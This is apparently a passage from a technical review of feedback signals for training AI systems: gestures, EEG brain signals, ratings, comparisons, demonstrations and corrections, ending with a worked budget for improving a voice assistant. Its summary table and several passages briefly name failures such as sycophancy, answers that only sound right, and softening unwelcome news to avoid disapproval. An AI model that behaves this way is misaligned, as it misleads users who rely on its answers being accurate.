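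A deliberate gesture of approval or disapproval may convey little more than a button press. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) used a hand sensor to measure the angle of the right hand, scoring thumbs up as +1 and thumbs down as −1. The formula had no neutral value, so any angle that didn't register as thumbs up counted as disapproval.

Some recent work uses gestures to instruct vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers built on language models. In *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a program finds the joints of a person's hand in the camera image and draws a line from the index finger towards the object. Once the hand has been still for a second, a vision-language model describes the gesture and what the robot should do next. An open palm, for instance, means the robot should hand the object over. After training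 on 270 demonstrations, the robot identified the right object in 26 of 30 trials and completed the handover in 24. Without this help, the same controller identified the right object in 14 trials and never completed the handover.

*EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used smart glasses that record the wearer's view, speech and gaze. When someone says "Give me this muffin" and points, a language model writes a fuller instruction and selects the video frame that shows the gesture most clearly. The robot's controller receives both. Across three tasks, the robot completed every step in 48.6% of trials, while systems that relied on language alone averaged below 7%. The comparison shows that the system conveyed what the gestures meant, but the researchers had designed the tasks so that words alone were not enough.

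In *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), users clicked on an object in the robot's camera view instead of pointing by hand, and a program then marked the object's outline for the controller. With kinds of object that had not appeared in training, the robot succeeded every time with clicks and 16.7% of the time with language alone.

These controllers learned from demonstrations in which the gesture was part of the request and the robot's movement was the example to copy. The projects did not train on gestures that rated the result or could serve as corrections, such as a user pointing again because the robot has picked up the wrong muffin.

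### Brain responses to a robot's mistakes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. When a person sees something go wrong, the recording often shows a characteristic change, called an error-related potential, within a second. This response is automatic, so in principle a robot could learn from someone who is just watching it.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A classifier estimates the probability that the EEG contains an error response, and the reward is

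brain reward = 1 − probability of an error response

If that probability is 20%, the action earns 0.8. The arm also received rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. Late in training, it succeeded 39% of the time. It never succeeded without the brain reward, and reached 54% with a hand-designed reward for staying close to a good path. Results varied widely between runs.

The EEG, however, came from an older recording of 12 people watching a different robot. The researchers replayed it while this arm trained, with no one watching. A program presumably decided when the arm had made a mistake and which kind of recording to play. The classifier was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, so the experiment is fair evidence that learning can work despite that much noise. It doesn't show that a person's brain would respond usefully to each movement of the arm.

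The best weight for the brain reward is also unclear. Kim and colleagues got their best results with the highest weight they tried, 0.7. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which a weight of 0.3 raised the success rate from 22% to 37%, but 0.5 lowered it to 14%. The standard deviations were between 32 and 45 percentage points, so these differences may be due to chance.

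### Brain signals with language models

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used EEG to decide whether an image generator should try again. Ten healthy participants (average age 21.5) wore 64-electrode caps while each rated 130 images as satisfactory or not. The best classifier predicted these ratings with 80.7% accuracy. Removing the electrodes over the front of the head lowered accuracy most, and removing those over the brain area that controls movement lowered it least. This suggests that the classifier was not just detecting that participants were preparing to press a button.

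When the classifier detects dissatisfaction, a multimodal language model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt, and the generator makes a new image. The loop stops when the classifier detects satisfaction or the system reaches its attempt limit. No model's weights change. The EEG signal determines only whether the loop continues, so the language model has to infer what was wrong with the image.

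The share of images that satisfied users rose from 64.8% to 92.4% with OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, and from 3.3% to 27.6% with the older Stable Diffusion XL. The main results compare final images with first attempts, not with images from prompts rewritten equally often without EEG. A rough calculation helps to separate the effect of the brain signal from that of rewriting. It assumes that rewriting did nothing, so every new image had the same chance of satisfying the user, and that the EEG classifier was right 80.7% of the time about good and bad images alike. Generating images until the classifier accepted one would then bring the satisfactory share to 89% for GPT-4o but only 13% for Stable Diffusion XL. The brain signal could therefore explain most of the gain with GPT-4o, while the rewritten prompts probably accounted for much of the gain with Stable Diffusion XL.

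The 80.7% figure may overstate how well the method would work in everyday use. Participants rated each image twice, and the researchers dropped trials in which the two ratings differed, which removed many of the hard cases. The researchers also used the button press to locate the relevant two seconds of EEG.

In conversation, it is harder to know which moment matters. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) tested four men, but only two of them for agreement. These two first watched a cursor jump around a grid and silently judged whether each jump brought it closer to a target. Classifiers trained on their EEG distinguished good jumps from bad ones with 67% and 64% accuracy, where anything above 56% was better than chance.

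The two men then talked with an AI agent that completed sentences with expected or unexpected words, as in "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." The classifier's output rose and fell throughout, with no clear response to the key words. The output also fluctuated between jumps when the researchers ran the classifier continuously on the original grid recordings. They did not pursue a statistical test of agreement in the conversation.

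Besides the timing problem, they suggest that judging a cursor's direction may differ too much from judging a word for the decoder to transfer. Unexpectedness is also a poor stand-in for disagreement, since a correct answer can be surprising. Decoding mental workload transferred better. As an AI agent set harder spelling words, the decoded workload of the other two men tended to rise, significantly for one. But high workload could mean either that an explanation was bad or that the subject was difficult.

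### Consent to an involuntary signal

Brain signals would be most useful for people who can't easily type, speak or press a button. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), for example, can take away movement and speech while leaving a person's preferences intact. Even a slow yes-or-no signal could be valuable to them. If three readings had independent errors and each was 80.7% accurate, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues propose their system for such users but haven't yet tested it with any. Someone who can't press a button also can't mark the relevant two seconds of the recording, so the system would have to time them from when the image appears.

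Involuntary reactions also have some appeal as feedback from people who can respond in other ways. They don't interrupt the task, and they may reveal discomfort that a person is too polite or too tired to report. But a quick reaction can differ from a considered judgment. Someone who learns that their symptoms need urgent attention may frown at an answer they will later be glad of, so a model trained to avoid frowns could learn to soften such news.

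Brain responses, like eye movements, are hard to withhold, so people who agree at the start of a session to wear a cap that records brain signals give much broader consent than they would by pressing a button after one answer. Zhang and colleagues call for informed consent, encryption and safeguards against decoding private thoughts and feelings without permission. A system could also request permission before using a decoded reaction for training.

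Those measures are hardest to apply for the people who have the most to gain. If EEG is someone's only way to communicate, they must also use it to refuse a request or stop the recording, and a classifier that is wrong one time in five could mistake a refusal for consent. A carer could switch the system off, but would first have to know that the person wanted it off.

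## Comparing and combining types of feedback

No experiment has compared all the signals described so far. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* comes closest, comparing six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. In six of the environments, a simulated body learns to walk, run or swim. In another, a robot arm sweeps an object into place, and the remaining three are driving tasks. A program generated all the feedback from each environment's true reward and from expert policies trained on that reward.

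| Type | What the program supplied | How the reward model learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip of behaviour | Squared error |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Bradley–Terry |
| Demonstration | An expert's clip | Bradley–Terry, with random behaviour as the loser |
| Correction | An expert's clip from the same starting point as a weaker one | Bradley–Terry, with the weaker clip as the loser |
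| Description | A score for a group of similar moments | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Bradley–Terry |

A clip rated 7 whose predicted rewards add up to 5 has a squared-error loss of (7 − 5)² = 4. Each reward model trained on 10,000 items of one type of feedback, and an agent then trained on that reward model.

With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in the swimming task. In three environments, agents trained on some types of feedback matched the experts. The success of descriptions is weak evidence that descriptions from people would work as well, because a program produced each one by averaging the true reward over a group of similar moments, which nearly revealed the reward itself. The researchers acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect.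 Demonstrations and corrections used the same expert clips and differed only in the behaviour ranked below them.

The researchers then added noise to the true reward before generating the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. But a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed. Agents came close to expert performance in the Humanoid task with reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward, while agents in the Ant task performed badly despite a high correlation. This is a reason for caution about studies that measure only the accuracy of a reward model, as the work on predicted gaze did. When the researchers reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons remained relatively effective.

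Averaging the six reward models matched the best single feedback type in HalfCheetah, a running task, but did no better than a typical type in Walker2d. In an earlier trial on HalfCheetah, combining any two types other than corrections worked better than using either alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that trial, and adding them to larger combinations lowered performance.

The study tested neither people nor language models. It also used the same number of items for every type of feedback, although a person would need far longer to give 10,000 demonstrations than 10,000 ratings. Simulated labels can also be misleading. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected feedback from crowdworkers because, in earlier work it cites, simulated labels often disagreed with human ones.

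### What unlimited feedback could reveal

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) examines which rewards would remain possible if a person gave all the feedback that a given type allows. It assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With two features, each possible reward is a point in a disc. Learning that one output is better than another rules out half the disc, and several such judgments leave a wedge. A narrower wedge means less doubt about what the person wants.

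Suppose a chatbot's answers have two features, detail and warmth. Answer A scores 2 for detail and 2 for warmth, B scores 3 and 0, and C scores 0 and 1. A user who gives both features a weight of 1 values A at 4, B at 3 and C at 1. The learner has to infer the weights, d for detail and w for warmth.

| Feedback | New constraint | Share of the disc left |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses A over B | w ≥ 0.5d | 50% |
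| The user writes A, which implies that it beats both B and C | w ≥ −2d | 25% |
| The user also chooses B over C | w ≤ 3d | 12.5% |

A single demonstration rules out more than a single comparison does, because it places A above every alternative. Writing A again would add nothing, but comparing B with C shows that warmth is worth at most three times as much as detail. Larian and colleagues proved that the complete set of comparisons leaves a smaller region than the complete set of demonstrations, of corrections or of emergency stops. The proof requires only that some comparison adds information that the other type of feedback can't.

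Comparisons may not have this advantage over corrections for chatbots. A corrected output starts from the same situation as the original, so the proof relies on comparisons between outputs with different starting points. For a chatbot, that would mean asking whether B answered its question better than some other answer did a different question, but raters normally compare answers to the same question. In the example, a user who edits C into B and later B into A reveals the whole ranking.

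These proofs compare everything that each type of feedback could ever reveal, but not how much each reveals per hour of a person's time. Larian and colleagues also simulated budgets of 1 to 20 items in a small grid world, though they didn't account for how long each item takes to give. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget, and comparisons came close only at 15 items or more.

The choice of question can matter more than the type of feedback. When Larian and colleagues chose questions at random in a world with lava, emergency stops taught the learner the reward better than comparisons did. The stops happened just before the agent touched lava, whereas the two random paths in a comparison rarely differed in whether they touched it. With carefully chosen questions and environments, the learner made almost no costly mistakes in new layouts, whichever type of feedback it used.

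### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

Developers often use demonstrations and comparisons in sequence. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine video games this way. An agent first imitated an expert. An annotator then compared 1.7-second clips of its play, and the agent trained on a reward model fitted to those choices. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

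Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires a lot of exploration. An agent that wanders at random gives the annotator little worth comparing. Poor feedback could also do harm. Demonstrations made results worse in Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly, and comparisons made them much worse in Private Eye. In most of these experiments, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons.

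Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that collecting demonstrations first and comparisons second is the most efficient order for their robot learner. The person decides what to demonstrate, but the robot can choose comparison questions that resolve whatever the demonstrations left unclear. It stops asking when the expected information is no longer worth the person's time. The person also has to be able to answer the questions. If a car's ideal merging speed could be anything from 20 to 30 miles per hour, asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would split the range in half, but nobody could feel the difference.

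*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) is the closest test of a fixed budget for language models. It split budgets of 100 to 20,000 training examples between SFT and preference training, in more than 1,000 runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best results usually came from a little SFT followed by more preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them for SFT, matched training on 20,000, three-quarters of them for SFT.

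Skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) altogether worsened results, particularly in mathematics, where the untuned model often gave an answer without any working. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT improved mathematics results by 15–20%.

In their main experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues assume that a demonstration costs the same as a choice. They cite prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human choice, but a long or specialised answer would cost much more to write. They recalculated their results for two tasks with demonstrations costing between one-fifth and ten times as much as choices. At most of these prices, it was still better to spend more on preferences after some initial SFT. GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, so that part of the study shows how to mix the two kinds of training but doesn't show how to allocate people's time.

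### Getting more from the same reading

In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, marking phrases added only 9% to the annotators' time. Four annotators compared the models trained on each kind of data, and the researchers converted their judgments to Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answers paired with full rewrites | 1612 |
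| Each rewriting step as a separate pair | 1634 |

The last method's 169-point lead over ordinary choices means its answers should win about 73% of the time. Its larger number of pairs explains little of this lead, since it still scored 1620 when CH-Wang and colleagues cut its data to the same 277 pairs as the others. The exact gap is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points), and annotators also ticked reasons and could add comments, so the gain can't be attributed to the marks alone. Still, this is good evidence that people who have already read two long answers should do more than pick one.

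Asking people to rate how good each answer is also takes little effort. Suppose a developer can either correct a dangerous dosage in one answer or improve the style of another. People would choose the improved version in both cases, so their choices wouldn't show that the dosage matters more. Whitfill and Slocum proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) that no method relying only on choices can systematically find the model people would most prefer. Adding ratings improved their models' results on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers. Larian and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because they assume that the same few features determine the reward everywhere and allow comparisons across situations.

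### One likelihood or several rewards

A developer can also learn one reward from all the feedback at once. Bıyık and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the demonstrations and the choices into a single likelihood, much like multiplying the odds from a choice and an edit in the earlier example. Each type of feedback has its own β.

Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihoods into a sum, so the closest counterpart for a language model is to add the losses, as Misra and colleagues did with the SFT and DPO losses when training on edits. With a single likelihood, a wrong β for one signal distorts the whole reward, and the developer may not be able to tell which signal caused the problem.

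Another way to combine types of feedback is to train a separate reward model for each and add their scores with chosen weights, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety. The scores first need a common scale, or the reward with the widest range will dominate the sum. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* also tried weighting each reward model by its confidence, which it estimated from the spread of several predictions. If one model predicts 1.0 with a spread of 0.5 and another predicts 0.4 with a spread of 0.1, their weights are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.1 = 10, and the combined reward is (2 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.4) / 12 = 0.5. But predictions with a small spread can still be wrong. For example, a reward model trained on hearts might consistently give high scores to responses that say goodbye, even when saying goodbye doesn't help the user.

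Separate rewards are easier to inspect, and a developer can use one as a veto instead of adding it to the others. They suit signals that measure different things, such as safety and charm. Combining signals in a single likelihood makes more sense when they are noisy evidence of the same preference.

### The signals side by side

According to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, demonstrations give a robot a lot of information but need an expert, while comparisons and ratings are easy to give but take many more rounds. The table extends this analysis to the other signals. Its last column gives a judgment about evidence from language models, including those that handle images or speech.

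| Signal | What one item tells | Human effort | Skill needed | Main bias | Typical alignment failure | Evidence for language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Which is better, but not why | Seconds to minutes | Judging the answer | Length and plausibility | Answers that only sound right | Strong |
| Demonstration | One good answer in full | High | Doing the task | The demonstrator's habits | Copied mistakes and unfounded claims | Strong |
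| Correction | What was wrong and a better version | Low if the person needed the fix anyway | Doing the task | People settle for acceptable work | Missed errors treated as approved | Moderate; many tests simulate the user |
| Thumbs or heart | That someone liked or disliked an answer | One click | None | Mood, and who bothers to react | Sycophancy | Strong that it changes behaviour, sometimes for the worse |
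| Accepted suggestion or copied answer | That the output seemed useful | None extra | None | Some good answers leave no trace | Avoiding difficult work | Moderate for code, weak for copying |
| Image scores and marks | How good an image is, or where it fails | Seconds to minutes | Little | Attractive faces and vivid colours | Decoration in place of the requested content | Moderate, mostly from separate image generators |
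| Speech ratings | How natural or helpful speech sounds | Minutes | Knowing the language | Voice may affect judgments of content | A pleasant voice that hides errors | Limited |
| Gaze and mouse movement | What the reader attended to | None extra | None | Page layout and difficult text | Untested; may reward text that holds attention | Weak |
| Decision time | How strong a preference may be | None extra | None | Reading time | Untested; may give weight to the wrong choices | Weak |
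| Gestures and faces | Approval, or an instruction | Little | None | Misread expressions | Untested; may soften bad news | Very weak as a reward |
| Brain signals | Possible surprise or dissatisfaction | Wearing electrodes | None | Wrong timing, or surprise taken for disapproval | Untested; may avoid unwelcome truths | Very weak |

### A voice assistant on a fixed budget

Suppose a company has $20,000 to improve a voice assistant. The assistant usually gets its facts right, but its answers sound like an article being read aloud, and it sometimes interrupts. The unit costs in this example are assumptions.

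| Purchase | Assumed unit cost | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken demonstrations | $3.00 | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| Ten-minute test conversations | $3.00 | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| Comparisons for training | $1.50 | 6,000 | $9,000 |
| Comparisons for the final test | $1.50 | 2,000 | $3,000 |
| Fact checks for the final test | $2.00 | 1,000 | $2,000 |

A demonstration costs $3, which covers five minutes of a skilled speaker's time at $30 an hour and 50 cents for checking. A comparison costs $1.50, which covers two and a half minutes from each of three listeners at $12 an hour. Three listeners are used because one listener's judgment is unreliable. A test conversation costs $3, with $2 for the tester and $1 for processing.

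The assistant first learns from demonstrations to use short sentences and no lists, so that the answers people later compare are worth hearing. Raghavendra and colleagues found that preferences began to help at roughly one thousand examples, though they studied text.

In the test conversations, people press a key whenever the assistant interrupts or keeps them waiting. A program then turns each timing mistake into a preference pair, as in the training of Moshi. At four mistakes per conversation, the company gets 4,000 pairs for 75 cents each.

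The company spends most of its training budget on comparisons of the improved assistant's own answers. Listeners score content and sound separately, and the company trains a reward model on each set of scores. The reward for sound counts only when the answer's content scores at least as high as the content of the original assistant's answer.

The final test uses new questions and new listeners. With 2,000 comparisons, the company can measure, to within about 2 percentage points, how often listeners prefer the new version. Because listeners may not notice a false statement in a pleasant voice, a quarter of the budget goes to testing, including fact checks. If 5% of answers are wrong, 1,000 checks will measure the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

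The company can also log thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and moments when users talk over the assistant, at almost no cost, but it should not use them as rewards. Someone who talks over an answer may be annoyed or may have heard enough. These signals are more useful for deciding which kinds of questions to include in the paid comparisons.

No experiment has tested this mix for speech, and the best mix would change if costs were different. If demonstrations cost $10 each, buying 1,000 would take half the budget, and the company would do better to buy about 300. If testers found only one timing mistake per conversation, each timing pair would cost $3, and scripted conversations with deliberate pauses might be a cheaper way to find them. Spending the first $500 on a small trial of each type would replace most of these assumptions with measured costs.
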